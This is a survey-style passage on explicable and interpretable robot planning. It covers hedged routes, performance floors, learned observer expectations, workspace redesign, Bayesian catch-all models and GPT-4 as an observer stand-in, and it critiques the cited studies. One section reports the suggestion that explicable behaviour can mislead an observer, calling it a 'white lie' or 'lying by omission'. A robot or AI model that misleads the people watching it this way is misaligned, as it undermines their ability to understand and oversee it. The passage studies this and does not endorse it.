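If the robot knows she holds M1, it can take B without saying anything, which gives an objective of 2α. Making A look best takes all three corrections, which gives an objective of 3. The robot therefore takes B when α is below 1.5.

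If she might hold either model, saying nothing no longer works.

| Times the robot states | Route expected under M1 | Route expected under M2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | A |
| B | C | B |
| B and C | B | B |
| A, B and C | A | A |

The other combinations also leave the two observers expecting different routes. The robot can therefore state two of the three times and take B, for an objective of 2 + 2α, or state all three and take A, for an objective of 3. It now takes B only when α is below 0.5. When α is between 0.5 and 1.5, uncertainty about the observer makes the robot switch to A, its own fastest route, because taking B would also require an explanation.

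The second row shows how a true statement can backfire. An observer with M2 already expects A, but if the robot tells her only that B takes 12 minutes, she will expect B.

The robot can explain less if it accepts some risk. If the probability p that she holds M1 is 0.6 and the robot needs to succeed only 60% of the time, it can take B without explaining anything.

### Words or minutes

Suppose the robot spends m minutes stating all three times before it leaves. Route A then takes 10 + m minutes in total, and its inexplicability score is 0 under both models. The hedged route C takes 16 minutes, so A with the message is faster if m is below 6, and it is less surprising for any m. Route B takes 12 minutes, so A with the message is faster than B only if m is below 2. If m is above 2, B is faster, but its inexplicability score would be 10 if she held M2.

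The robot should also compare sending the message with taking A and saying nothing. At p = 0.6, A has an expected score of 4.8, so with a weight of 1 on the score, the message is worthwhile if it takes less than 4.8 minutes. Only an observer with M1 needs the message, so first asking which model the observer has would save time on average if the question took less than 40% as long as the message.

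Stating three travel times takes seconds, so in this example the robot should normally state them. It may do better to hedge in three situations.

Sometimes the robot can't communicate with the observer. Chakraborti and colleagues cite a robot in a collapsed building and a rover on Mars, both of which may have limited bandwidth. The observer may also be out of earshot or away from her screen. The robot then has to choose among the routes using the decision rules for an observer it can't inform.

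Sometimes the message distracts the listener. In balanced planning, the number of corrections represents the work of both sending and understanding them, but one interruption may disrupt a commander directing a rescue team by radio more than several sentences at a quieter time. A robot that talks while it drives saves travel time but doesn't reduce this distraction. Spoken dialogue can also be slow. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a robot that generated its speech with a language model and one that followed a script. Overall usability didn't differ significantly. Some participants found the scripted robot repetitive, while others complained of inappropriate answers and long delays from the language model. A planner should include these delays in m.

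Both methods assume that the observer accepts every correction, but she may not believe the robot. Suppose she holds M1 and believes the message with probability b. Route A then scores 8(1 − b) on average, and C scores 3 under M1, so A with the message is less surprising on average only if b is above 5/8. A robot that wants to limit its worst score should take C unless it is confident that she will believe it, because A scores 8 if she doesn't. In the 2019 study, the researchers had told participants that their map might differ from the robot's, which probably made them more willing to accept corrections than an observer who trusted her map.

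### The closest published planners

In *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, Zhang and Williams (2023) describe a method close to planning for a set of candidate models. Their robot keeps several possible worlds, each with its own list of constraints on the task, and ranks them by how plausible each team member finds them. It then decides whether to adapt to its teammates or communicate with them.

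In one example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person gets coffee or orange juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person may think any combination will do. The robot can wait to see which drink the person takes and then fetch the right container. It can explain the rule, which is more useful if it has to fetch the container first. It can also announce that they are having coffee, which leads to the right result without explaining the rule. If the person has already chosen a drink but the robot doesn't know which, it can wait or ask.

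The robot decides what to do by simulating several steps ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Zhang and Williams report that their robot is better equipped for teams whose members don't share a mental model. But the robot aims for the team to finish the task, so its plan doesn't have to look optimal to anyone. It also ranks the possible worlds by plausibility but doesn't give them probabilities, so it can't weigh a small chance of confusion against a short delay.

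*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) also uses possible worlds, but its worlds represent what the person is unsure about, for example because the person missed part of the robot's work. The planner schedules communication in advance and keeps it to a minimum. If the person is unsure of a fact that matters for the next part of the task, the robot can state it or the person can ask. Handling a set of candidate models would require another layer of uncertainty, because the robot would also be unsure what the person is unsure about.

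### When the person corrects the robot

An observer who doesn't believe a correction may have good reason, and the robot should then be able to learn from her. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, the goal is to find statements from both sides that minimise the sum of two distances, one between what the robot does and what the person expects, and the other between what the person does and what the robot expects. The dialogue ends when both distances are small enough.

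The person starts the dialogue by interrupting, and the robot starts it when the person does something unexpected. A language model then infers whose knowledge is incomplete and which facts are missing. If the person lacks a fact, the robot states it and asks them to repeat it. Their reply would show whether they understood the correction, but not whether they believed it.

This is still a proposal. The 2025 paper describes a planned experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, each with some facts the other lacks, but it reports no results. The experiment would also leave out the hardest case, where the two must decide who is wrong, because everything they believe at the start is true.

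*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* reports results for a robot arm on a wheelchair. If the robot says it can't use the microwave because the door is closed, the user can reply that the door is open, and the robot changes its model. If the robot can't see an object, it may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view.

The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It was right in 100% of cases when explaining that an object was missing from its model, 78.8% when explaining which precondition an action lacked, and 78.1% when suggesting how to recover. Many errors about preconditions came from obscure names in the robot's database, such as a cabinet listed under its Ikea product name. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the accuracy for preconditions to 92.4%. A language model that saw the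 same images but not the robot's models did considerably worse on all three tasks.

These figures average two sets of ratings, one from an author and one from the same language model that ran the system. The two sets agreed closely, but neither rater was independent. In the trial with the real robot, the experimenters gave the commands, and they have yet to run a user study.

The system also changes the robot's model whenever the user contradicts it about the current state of the room, without weighing who is more likely to be right. That is reasonable for a user sitting in front of the microwave, but not for the hospital supervisor with her old map. The robot explains only why it can't perform the next action. Its developers leave explanations of why a whole plan is optimal to later work, so the robot can't yet choose between giving an explanation and taking a detour.

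## What explicability costs the robot: performance floors and redesigned workspaces

If a robot can't explain itself, or the observer wouldn't believe the explanation, the robot's actions have to make sense on their own, which usually slows it down. Under the worst-case rule, the robot in the three-route example spends 16 minutes on a journey it could finish in 10. The rule sets no limit on the delay, so the robot would still choose route C if C took an hour. A designer can limit the delay by setting a performance floor, the lowest task return the robot may accept in order to be explicable.

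Hanni and colleagues built their planner around a performance floor. In their motivating example, a robot arm hands a box to a person who expects it to put the box close to her, beside a cup. The robot should do so if the cup is empty. But if the cup is full, a spill could cause an electric shock, so the robot should put the box further away, even though she may not understand why.

### Why a weight gives no guarantee

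Let V_R(π, s) be the return of policy π from state s in the robot's own MDP, V\*(s) the best return from that state, and V_H(π, s) the return in the observer's MDP. The planner looks for a policy that maximises

V_H(π, s), subject to V_R(π, s) ≥ δ V\*(s) in every state s.

The designer picks a δ above 0 and at most 1. With δ = 0.9, the robot may give up as much as a tenth of its best return.

Earlier explicable planners mostly maximised a weighted sum, which in this notation is V_R + λV_H. Suppose the robot has three policies with these made-up returns:

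| Policy | Return in the robot's model | Return in the observer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own best | 100 | 0 |
| Compromise | 90 | 15 |
| What the observer expects | 50 | 100 |

The robot follows its own best policy when λ is below 0.5. Above 0.5, it does what the observer expects and loses half its return. No value of λ produces the compromise, but a performance floor of δ = 0.9 does.

The designer could find a harmless weight for this table by trial and error, but the same weight might do damage on another problem, because a large enough gain in the observer's model can outweigh any loss in the robot's own. If the observer's returns were ten times as large, the switch would happen at λ = 0.05, so a robot with a weight of 0.1 would also lose half its return.

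The floor applies in every state because the robot might start from any of them, so it also holds partway through a task. If it applied only at the start, a policy could perform very badly in a state the robot rarely reaches, because that state would hardly affect the average.

### Why there may be several best policies

In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is best from every state, but a performance floor removes that guarantee. Suppose a delivery earns the robot 100, and the route has possible detours at the entrance and halfway. Each detour lowers the robot's own return by 6, so with δ = 0.9 it can take either but not both. The entrance detour adds 5 to the return in the observer's model, and the halfway detour adds 3.

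The policy with the early detour is better for a robot at the entrance, by 5 to 3, but the one with the late detour is better from halfway, by 3 to 0. Neither dominates the other, since a dominating policy must be at least as good from every state and better from at least one. The Pareto set contains every policy that meets the floor and that no other such policy dominates. The designer then has to choose from this set, for example by preferring routes with fewer turns.

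The planner begins by pruning actions. For each action in each state, it computes the return if the robot takes that action once and acts as well as possible afterwards. If this return is below the floor, no policy that uses the action can meet the floor, so the planner deletes the action. Some policies that fall below the floor survive, such as the one with both detours, because neither detour alone pushes the return below the floor.

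An older pruning rule by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) is stricter because it replaces δ with 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.9, this deletes any action that loses more than 0.5% of the return. It provides a worst-case guarantee, but it would delete both detours in the example, although the robot could take one and still meet the performance floor.

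### An exact search and a greedy one

The exact search starts from the robot's own best policy, which always meets the floor. Each step replaces one action with another that is no better in the robot's model, so the new policy is no better from any state. If a policy falls below the floor, the search can therefore discard it and all its descendants in the search tree. It keeps the remaining policies that no other dominates in the observer's model.

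This search finds the whole Pareto set. If a policy in the set differs from the robot's own best policy, at least one of the differing actions can be changed back to the robot's preferred action without lowering the robot's return from any state. Repeating this leads back to the robot's best policy, and every policy along the way meets the floor. The search can therefore follow the same path in reverse to reach any policy in the set.

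The greedy search also starts from the robot's own best policy, but it follows only one sequence of changes. In each state, it looks for an action that does at least as well in the observer's model, and accepts the change if the policy still meets the floor. It stops when no such change is left.

Hanni and colleagues' proof that the greedy search always ends in the Pareto set seems to have a gap. Suppose the early detour adds only 2 in the observer's model and the late one adds 5. Taking only the late detour is now better from both states. But if the greedy search considers the entrance first, it accepts the early detour and then rejects the late one, because the two together break the floor. It can't swap them, since dropping the early detour alone would lower the observer's return. It ends with a gain of 2 when 5 was available. The proof assumes that if a better policy exists, some single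 change towards it will meet the floor.

### A cliff, a cave and a vase

One test problem is a 4-by-5 grid with a cliff along one side. Reaching the goal earns 100, falling off loses 100 and each step loses 1. The robot can walk along the edge without slipping. The observer thinks the robot drifts sideways 20% of the time and that the ground is rougher near the cliff, so she expects it to stay as far from the cliff as possible.

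Hanni and colleagues use this problem to show how a designer might choose δ. Walking along the edge gives a return of 94, and the longest detour that avoids the cliff gives 90. Falling off gives far less, so δ = 90/94, or about 0.957, would allow the safe routes and rule out falling. They treat this as a first estimate because it ignores discounting, which lowers a detour's return further because the robot reaches the goal reward later.

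They also tested a cliff world 100 squares long and a cave with a monster, the wumpus, that moves towards the robot. The table gives their results for δ = 0.90 on a laptop.

| Problem | Policies tried by exact search | Exact search | Policies in Pareto set | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff | about 149,000 | 90.3 min | 3 | 0.01 min |
| Large cliff | 2,060 | 25.0 min | 2 | 0.4 min |
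| Cave | 729 | 42.1 min | 197 | 0.2 min |

The small cliff world has 16 states in which the robot must choose an action, which gives about 4.3 billion possible policies. The exact search skips nearly all of them but still takes an hour and a half. Lowering the performance floor slows the search because more policies qualify. It took 4.3 minutes at δ = 0.93 and 164 minutes at δ = 0.85. Pruning helped most in the cave, where the exact search took 359 minutes without it.

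The larger problems took less time only because the researchers simplified them. The large cliff world has 301 such states and the cave has 2,116, so they sorted the states into 10 and 15 groups respectively and made the robot take the same action throughout each group. The guarantees then hold only if all the states in a group require the same action. Hanni and colleagues say that the number of policies can still grow very rapidly in complex problems.

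In the cave, each of two gold coins is worth 30, leaving is worth 100, and meeting the wumpus loses 100. The robot's own best policy collects both coins while staying close to the wumpus. The observer thinks the robot's movements are unreliable, so she expects it to keep its distance and take only one coin. With δ = 0.90, the robot collects both coins by a longer path that mostly stays away from the wumpus. Leaving a coin behind would put it below the performance floor. Ignoring discounting and the small penalty for each step, collecting both coins and leaving is worth 160, so the floor is about 0.90 × 160 = 144, and leaving with one coin is worth only 130.

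A physical robot then helped set a table by fetching a napkin. The user expected the napkin beside her plate, but a vase of water blocked the robot's arm. The robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin next to the vase, away from her. With δ = 0.85, it picked up the napkin, drove round to her side and put it by the plate. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way, then put the napkin by the plate.

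The lower floor made the robot take a risk that the floor was supposed to prevent. In the robot's own model, each attempt to move the vase has a 5% chance of knocking it over. The observer may not have gained anything either, because each plan puts the napkin where she wanted it and contains one step she would consider unnecessary. The paper reports no ratings from observers.

### What the floor leaves open

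The vase shows a limit of using return to measure safety. Return is an average, so it can stay high despite a small chance of disaster. In the small cliff world, a floor of 0.90 is a return of 84.6. Suppose the robot could slip, and a policy reached the goal with a return of 94 unless the robot fell. If the robot fell with probability p, the average return would be 94 − 194p, which stays above the floor until p reaches about 4.8%.

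The floor also works only if returns are positive. In the three-route example, suppose a delivery is worth 20 points and each minute subtracts one. Route A takes 10 minutes, so the best return is 10, and δ = 0.75 gives a floor of 7.5. The robot may then take any route of up to 12.5 minutes. But if the designer gives no points for the delivery, the best return is −10 and the floor is −7.5, which no route can meet.

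Even when returns are positive, the size of the reward changes what δ means. If the delivery is worth 100 points, then with the same routes and δ, the best return is 90, the floor is 67.5, and the robot may take up to 32.5 minutes. Limiting the loss directly, for example to 2.5 minutes, is often clearer because it works whatever the reward is and whether returns are positive or negative.

### One floor for several candidate models

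A designer could extend the planner by Hanni and colleagues to a candidate set by looking for the policy that maximises

min V_i(π), over all candidate models i,

under the same floor in the robot's own model. To compare inexplicability scores instead of returns, the designer would subtract each candidate's best possible return first.

With this extension, the robot never loses more than a share 1 − δ of its best return, however many candidates the set contains. The constraint sets a floor on return that depends only on δ and the robot's own model, so adding a candidate can change which permitted policy the robot prefers but not which policies are permitted. If returns are positive, at least one policy always qualifies, because the robot's own best policy meets any floor.

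The observer has no such protection, because the floor may rule out the policies that would have helped. Suppose the robot may take at most 12.5 minutes in the three-route example, which makes route C too slow. A's worst score is 8 and B's is 10, so under the worst-case rule the robot takes A, as it would have if nobody had been watching. The guaranteed score worsens from 4 to 8.

The limit has a smaller effect on a robot that averages over the candidate models. If the observer holds M1 with probability 0.6, the robot takes B, with an expected score of 4.0 instead of C's 3.4. A designer who combines a floor with the worst-case rule should therefore check that the floor leaves at least one hedging policy, since any limit below 16 minutes rules out the only one in this example.

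Much of the exact search would carry over. Pruning uses only the robot's own model, so the search would visit the same policies, but it would have to evaluate each one in every candidate model. The greedy search is less suitable because changing an action can help under one model and hurt under another. The worst case may improve only after several changes, none of which improves it alone.

### Learning what people expect

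A designer who can't write down the observer's MDP can try to learn what she expects. In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang (2022) do this for robots with continuous states and actions. They compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. If p_R is the probability of each trajectory under the robot's policy and p_H is the probability the observer would give it, the robot maximises

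expected return − λ × average of log(p_R / p_H) over the robot's trajectories.

The average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when the robot does each thing exactly as often as she expects.

The robot doesn't know p_H. For each step, log p_H is the sum of two parts: how likely she considers the action, and how likely she considers its result. The method doesn't separate these parts. It learns a single number u for each state and action from people who look at pairs of clips and say which one they expected more. If the total of u is U₁ for one clip and U₂ for the other, the model predicts that a person will pick the first with probability

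e^U₁ / (e^U₁ + e^U₂).

The learned number then becomes an extra reward. As a side effect, the mathematics also creates a strange incentive for a robot near people. The robot earns a bonus for being where outcomes are more random, because its choices matter less there and differences from the expected policy are harder to see.

Gong and Zhang tested the method on four simulated navigation problems, using a program in place of the observer. In two of them, the observer overestimates how easily the robot falls into a pit. In the other two, the observer thinks the robot slips on ice and copes well with sand, but it is good on ice and bad on sand.

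| Problem | Return, task only | Return, explicable | Mismatch, task only | Mismatch, explicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, first layout | 97.5 | 95.5 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Pit, second layout | 95.7 | 94.1 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Robot gets stuck on sand | 94.5 | 96.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Robot is slow on sand | 93.3 | 92.4 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The paper reports explicability scores of about 90, but by its own definition the score can't be above zero. The figures make sense if they include the return. The mismatch columns in the table rely on that interpretation and subtract the return.

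On three of the problems, the explicable robot lost between 1% and 2% of its return. On the other, it did better than the robot trained only for the task, which suggests that the latter's training hadn't found the best policy. The explicable robot also chose sensibly between ice and sand, taking the sandy route she expected when sand only slowed it down and the icy route when it would have got stuck in the sand. However, the researchers tuned λ by hand, to values between 2.0 and 2.8, and the method doesn't guarantee that the same weights would work on other problems.

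Their user study shows why such a guarantee matters. A simulated car had to react when the car in front suddenly slowed on a sleety day. Of 14 participants, 12 expected the brakes to work well. Eleven other people then rated three ways of driving from 1 to 10. The car that optimized only for the task changed lane at once, the efficient choice, and scored 5.0. A car trained only on what people expected braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front, yet it scored higher, at 5.9. The explicable car braked first and then changed lane, and scored 7.6.

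On average, people rated the dangerous car higher than the one that avoided the danger, but with only 11 raters that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a significant difference among the three cars (p = 0.037), but they analyzed the 33 ratings as if each came from a different person, and they report no comparisons between pairs of cars.

The more recent *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) uses learning to maximise explicability, subject to separate limits on safety and task return. Separate limits suit cases like the vase better, because a good average return can no longer make up for breaking the safety limit. The method also aims to keep risk low during training as well as afterwards, because a robot that learns by trial and error may try actions before it finds out that they are unsafe.

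### Paying once instead of every time

A robot that takes a detour to look sensible loses time on every journey. If it does the same job in the same place each day, changing the workspace may be better. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* gives the example of a robot waiter that carries food from a kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to pass between the tables, but it can't, so it goes around them. If the owner puts up barriers between the tables, customers can see that the robot can't pass, and its usual route looks normal.

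The program compares sets of changes and picks the one that minimises

α × (total inexplicability) + β × (cost of the changes) + κ × T × (average cost of the robot's plan),

where T is the number of times the robot does a task and α, β and κ are weights. The last term matters because some changes make the robot easy to understand but useless. A robot in a cage never surprises anyone.

Inexplicability counts for less as time passes, because people get used to a robot's habits. If IE is the lowest score the robot can achieve, averaged over its tasks, the total over T repetitions is

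IE + γIE + γ²IE + … = IE × (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

Here γ describes how much of the surprise persists from one repetition to the next. With γ = 0.9, ten repetitions count as much as about 6.5 first encounters, and the total never exceeds 10, however many repetitions there are.

In the restaurant, the program could put a barrier in any of six places, which gives 64 combinations. It used α = 1, β = 30, κ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9. When the robot served a customer only once, the program added no barriers, whether there was one booth to serve or two. When the robot served each customer up to ten times, it added two. If each barrier counts as one unit, two of them add 60 to the total. Adding them then lowers the total over one repetition only if the average score is above 60, but over ten repetitions a score above about 9.2 is enough.

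Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the method on 20 design problems in each of three standard planning domains. The table shows the averages for ten repetitions.

| Domain | Number of changes | Fall in inexplicability | Rise in the robot's plan cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1.25 | 84.5% | 9.6% |
| Grid | 0.75 | 59.3% | 0% |
| Driverlog | 1.2 | 39.3% | 14.8% |

The changes in Grid affected only what the observer believed, so the robot's plans didn't get longer. She thought the robot could move diagonally, and each change removed a diagonal move from her model. In practice, somebody would have to tell her about these changes, so this kind of redesign is an explanation given in advance. In the other two domains, the changes made the robot follow extra rules, such as having the driver get out before anyone unloads the truck.

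The percentages for Grid should be read with some caution. The program scores a plan by raising e to the power of the cost difference, so a difference of 4 counts as about 55 and a difference of 10 as about 22,000. A few problems with large differences therefore dominate the average. The reported fall of 93.7% in Grid's total cost for a single repetition also looks like a misprint, because the fall calculated from the separate terms is about 59%.

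Under the formula, redesign can become less worthwhile the longer the robot works, because the robot carries out the extra actions every time while the observer's surprise fades. In a Driverlog problem with γ = 0.9, the program made changes for short horizons but none for 50 repetitions. Based on the average Driverlog figures at ten repetitions, a redesign would stop being worthwhile after about 25 repetitions. This result depends on whether people get used to odd behaviour at the assumed rate, which the experiments didn't test, and the surprise doesn't fade if new customers keep arriving.

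### A redesign that suits both observers

The method assumes the mental model is known, but a redesign can also help when the robot is unsure which model the observer holds. If she can see that a route is closed, she stops expecting the robot to take it, whatever she believed before, so the robot doesn't have to find out which model she had.

In the three-route example, an observer with M1 thinks B is the fastest route and A the slowest, and one with M2 thinks the reverse. Suppose a designer can close B or C with a barrier that both observers would notice.

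| Routes closed | Expected under M1 | Expected under M2 | Lowest worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | A | 4, from C |
| B | C | A | 4, from C |
| C | B | A | 8, from A |
| B and C | A | A | 0, from A |

Closing both routes makes the two models predict the same plan. The robot can then take its fastest route without surprising either observer. This saves six minutes per delivery compared with hedging on route C, so the time saved over ten deliveries offsets barriers that require the equivalent of an hour's work.

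Neither barrier helps without the other. Closing only B changes what one observer expects but leaves the guaranteed score at 4, and closing only C lowers that score by removing the route that suited both observers moderately well. A search that added one barrier at a time and stopped when the score didn't improve would add neither. The breadth-first search by Kulkarni and colleagues avoids this because it also considers combinations of changes.

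The disadvantage is that if something later blocks route A, the robot has no other way to the ward unless somebody removes a barrier. A "robots use route A" sign might work as well for less money, if people read it.

### When nobody can calculate the mismatch

A robot can surprise someone with the state it leaves behind as well as with the actions it takes. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a person who asks a robot to water some plants under heat lamps. She expects it to use a watering pail, but it uses a hose, soaks the lamps and starts a fire. The robot has technically done what she asked, because the plants have been watered.

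They define goal state divergence as the set of facts that are true at the end of one plan and false at the end of the other. Suppose she expects "plants watered" and "pail empty", and the robot's plan ends with "plants watered", "lamps broken" and "greenhouse on fire". The end states differ on three facts. The measure counts every fact equally, so the pail not being empty adds as much to the divergence as the fire does.

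Even if the robot knows the human's model, it may not know which plan she has in mind. Sikes and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds, which are the largest and smallest number of differences possible between a valid plan in her model and a valid plan in the robot's. If the upper bound is zero, the robot can't surprise her with the result, whichever plans they choose.

An ordinary planner can find both bounds. The program combines the two models into one problem, in which the planner completes a plan in the human's model, then one in the robot's, and compares the facts one at a time. To find the upper bound, the program gives each matching fact a very large penalty and each differing fact none, so the solution with the lowest total penalty is the pair of plans that differ most. Swapping the penalties gives the lower bound.

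The design problem is to find the cheapest changes that keep both bounds within chosen limits. The program tries small sets of changes first. It looks for changes that bring the lower bound to zero, then tests whether the upper bound is within its limit. On 25 problems from five standard domains, this took about 4 to 118 seconds and was 1.5 to 5.4 times as fast as going through the possible designs one by one.

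A lower bound of zero offers little reassurance because it shows only that some pair of plans would match. The upper bound is too pessimistic because it covers every valid plan, including absurdly long ones that nobody would expect or carry out. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse would probably stop the robot from using it, but a plan that fetches the hose would still exist, so the bound wouldn't change. The designer would have to remove the hose to lower the bound.

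The method could also cover a set of candidate models. Sikes and colleagues suggest that a designer with several tasks could use the largest bound across them. Using the largest upper bound across the candidate models would likewise limit the mismatch for every observer they represent. But each bound already allows for plans that no one would choose, so adding observers might lead the designer to remove a lot of useful equipment.

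## When the observer's model is not in the set

A barrier, a hedged route or a conformant explanation is guaranteed to work only if the observer's mental model is in the robot's candidate set. In the 2018 tests of conformant explanations, the researchers made sure that the listener's real model was always one of the candidates, but there is no such guarantee when a robot is in actual use.

Suppose the hospital robot tells its supervisor that rubble blocks the north corridor and that the ramp is free of ice. This explanation makes the loading bay the best route in all four candidate models. But she remembers a covered walkway that would take 8 minutes, and doesn't know that the hospital demolished it last year. She accepts both corrections and still thinks the robot has chosen a slow route. None of the four models includes the walkway, so no calculation over them could have revealed the problem.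 If 5% of supervisors remember the walkway, the explanation fails for at least that many.

The models in a set can also differ in form from a person's beliefs. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* assumes that the user's idea of the robot has the same variables as the robot's own model and differs only in their probabilities. If a user thinks the robot is "in a hurry", there may be no variable that represents that belief.

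Learning from the observer's reactions doesn't solve this, because Bayes' rule only moves belief between the models on the list. Suppose M1 and M2 are equally likely, and the observer's reaction has probability 0.02 under M1 and 0.001 under M2. The reaction is unlikely under both models, but the robot's belief in M1 still rises to 0.95.

### A model for everything else

Observers face the same problem when they try to understand a robot. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) describes a floor manager watching an office robot. She thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail, but she knows it might have a goal she hasn't considered. The formulation represents her beliefs with one model for each goal she has in mind, plus a catch-all, M₀, for the possibility that none of those models is right.

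She starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it as she watches. For this she needs a likelihood, which is how probable a behaviour τ would be if a model M were true. A common choice is

P(τ | M) ∝ e^(−βC(τ)),

where C(τ) is the cost of the behaviour in M, and β is how strongly she expects low-cost behaviour. A low β can represent someone who can't distinguish between plans of similar cost. M₀ corresponds to β = 0, which makes every behaviour equally likely, as if the robot acted at random. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that she gives M₀ a lower prior than her other models.

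Behaviour is inexplicable to the extent that it raises her belief in M₀. The explicability score is proportional to her total belief in the other models:

E(τ) ∝ Σ P(M | τ) over all M except M₀ = 1 − P(M₀ | τ).

The planner minimises a weighted sum of P(M₀ | τ) over the steps of the plan, and a designer can set the weights to count confusion throughout the plan or only at the end.

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers for two routes.

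| | Coffee | Mail | M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of route 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Belief after route 1 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Likelihood of route 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Belief after route 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

For route 1, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.009, 0.036 and 0.003, so the posterior probability of M₀ is 0.003/0.048, or about 0.06. For route 2, it is 0.003/0.0039, or about 0.77, so the manager concludes that she has misunderstood the robot.

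If the robot is delivering coffee, route 1 is explicable but misleading, because it leaves her 75% sure that the robot is delivering mail. The score depends only on whether any of her models explains the behaviour, even a wrong one. When the observer's models don't include the robot's true one, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that explicable behaviour could count as a white lie. The robot could instead choose, from the plans that are optimal in its own model, the one the observer most expects, which they describe as lying only by omission.

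If the observer has just one model besides M₀ and only the finished plan counts, this measure ranks plans in the same order as the cost difference. But the size of the score depends on what else the robot could have done. Suppose the hospital supervisor has her old map, β is 0.5 and her prior for M₀ is 0.1. If the north corridor, the loading bay and the east wing are the only routes she knows, taking the loading bay raises her belief in M₀ to 0.24, and taking the east wing raises it to 0.59. If she also knew two other routes of 7 minutes each, the cost difference for the loading bay would still be 4 minutes, but taking it would raise her belief to 0.28 because the robot would have passed over more routes that she would have preferred.

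If the observer's set doesn't include M₀, a strange plan can seem to reveal the robot's goal. Suppose a long detour has a likelihood of 0.001 if the robot is delivering coffee and 0.00001 if it is delivering mail. A manager who considered only these two goals would be 99% sure of coffee. If her set also included M₀, with the prior and likelihood in the table, she would assign 13% to coffee and 87% to M₀.

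A robot could use a catch-all of its own when it tries to identify the observer, although the 2021 paper doesn't develop this. Suppose it gives a prior of 0.1 to "none of my candidates is right", under which five possible reactions are equally likely, and splits the rest between M1 and M2. After the reaction that neither model predicted, its belief in the catch-all is 0.68 and its belief in M1 is only 0.31. The robot would then have a reason to stop relying on the set.

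A set that contains the observer's model at the start may not contain it later, because a surprised observer may invent a new explanation for what the robot did and use it to judge what the robot does next. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why people get used to odd behaviour, and that longer interactions may need a way to identify these new explanations. They had run only preliminary studies of whether people respond as the framework predicts.

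### When the robot doesn't know her priors

The observer's priors strongly affect the score. If the manager's prior for M₀ were 0.01 instead of 0.10, with the rest still split equally, route 2 would raise the probability of M₀ to only 0.23. The 2021 paper treats these priors as given, but a robot will rarely know how suspicious an observer is.

The framework can be extended to cover this by making each candidate an observer with her own priors over several models, rather than a single mental model as in the earlier examples. The robot assigns each observer a probability, so it has a distribution over distributions. It computes the score separately for each observer, then takes the average or the worst case.

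Suppose the manager is equally likely to be trusting, with a prior of 0.01 for M₀, or suspicious, with a prior of 0.19. Route 2 raises the probability of M₀ to 0.23 for the trusting manager and 0.88 for the suspicious one, an average of 0.55.

Averaging the priors first, which gives 0.10 and the earlier answer of 0.77, is wrong because it gives more weight to the suspicious manager, who considered route 2 more likely. In effect, it uses the robot's choice of route as evidence about who is watching.

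The extra layer also makes planning harder. Sreedharan and colleagues propose a planner that tracks the observer's belief in each model as the robot acts. A robot that is unsure of the observer's priors would have to track a separate set of beliefs for every possible observer. Those possible observers could still leave out the real one, such as a manager who saw another robot crash this morning and gives M₀ a prior of 0.5.

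### Language models in place of an observer

A designer who can't list everything an observer might believe could use a large language model as a stand-in for the observer. The robot would describe its plan and ask the language model whether a person watching would find it explicable. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this with late-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*.

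They took five settings from earlier research, including the Fetch robot and search and rescue, and wrote four situations for each. These covered explicable, legible and predictable behaviour, as well as behaviour that hides the robot's goal. Each prompt described the robot and its plan and defined the type of behaviour. They then asked the language model whether the plan fitted the definition from the observer's point of view and had it choose a reason from a list. One hundred people, 20 per setting, answered the same questions.

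GPT-4's answers looked much like the participants'. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, gave 0.04, below the researchers' threshold of 0.294 for a significant difference. But the test compares only the overall distributions, so it could miss differences in which situations GPT-4 and the participants got wrong. Participants also rated GPT-4's explanations from 1 to 5. The average was at least 4.0 for three types of behaviour, but only 3.47 for explicability.

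Verma and colleagues then tried three further tests:

- They added details that should make no difference, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent" that the observer can't read. GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four types of behaviour.
- They added a sentence stating that the observer couldn't see the robot, and offered "Can't say" as an answer. GPT-4 was right in only one of the 20 situations.
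- They asked the same question ten times, and GPT-4 switched between yes and no. This is the weakest of the three results, because they set the randomness of the answers to its maximum.

They also showed 20 other people a video of a real Fetch robot picking up a block and moving to one side. 90% of them recognised the movement as legible, and 85% still did when the robot had an unreadable label. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% correctly chose "Can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images reported that it couldn't see the robot acting, but still got the legibility question wrong.

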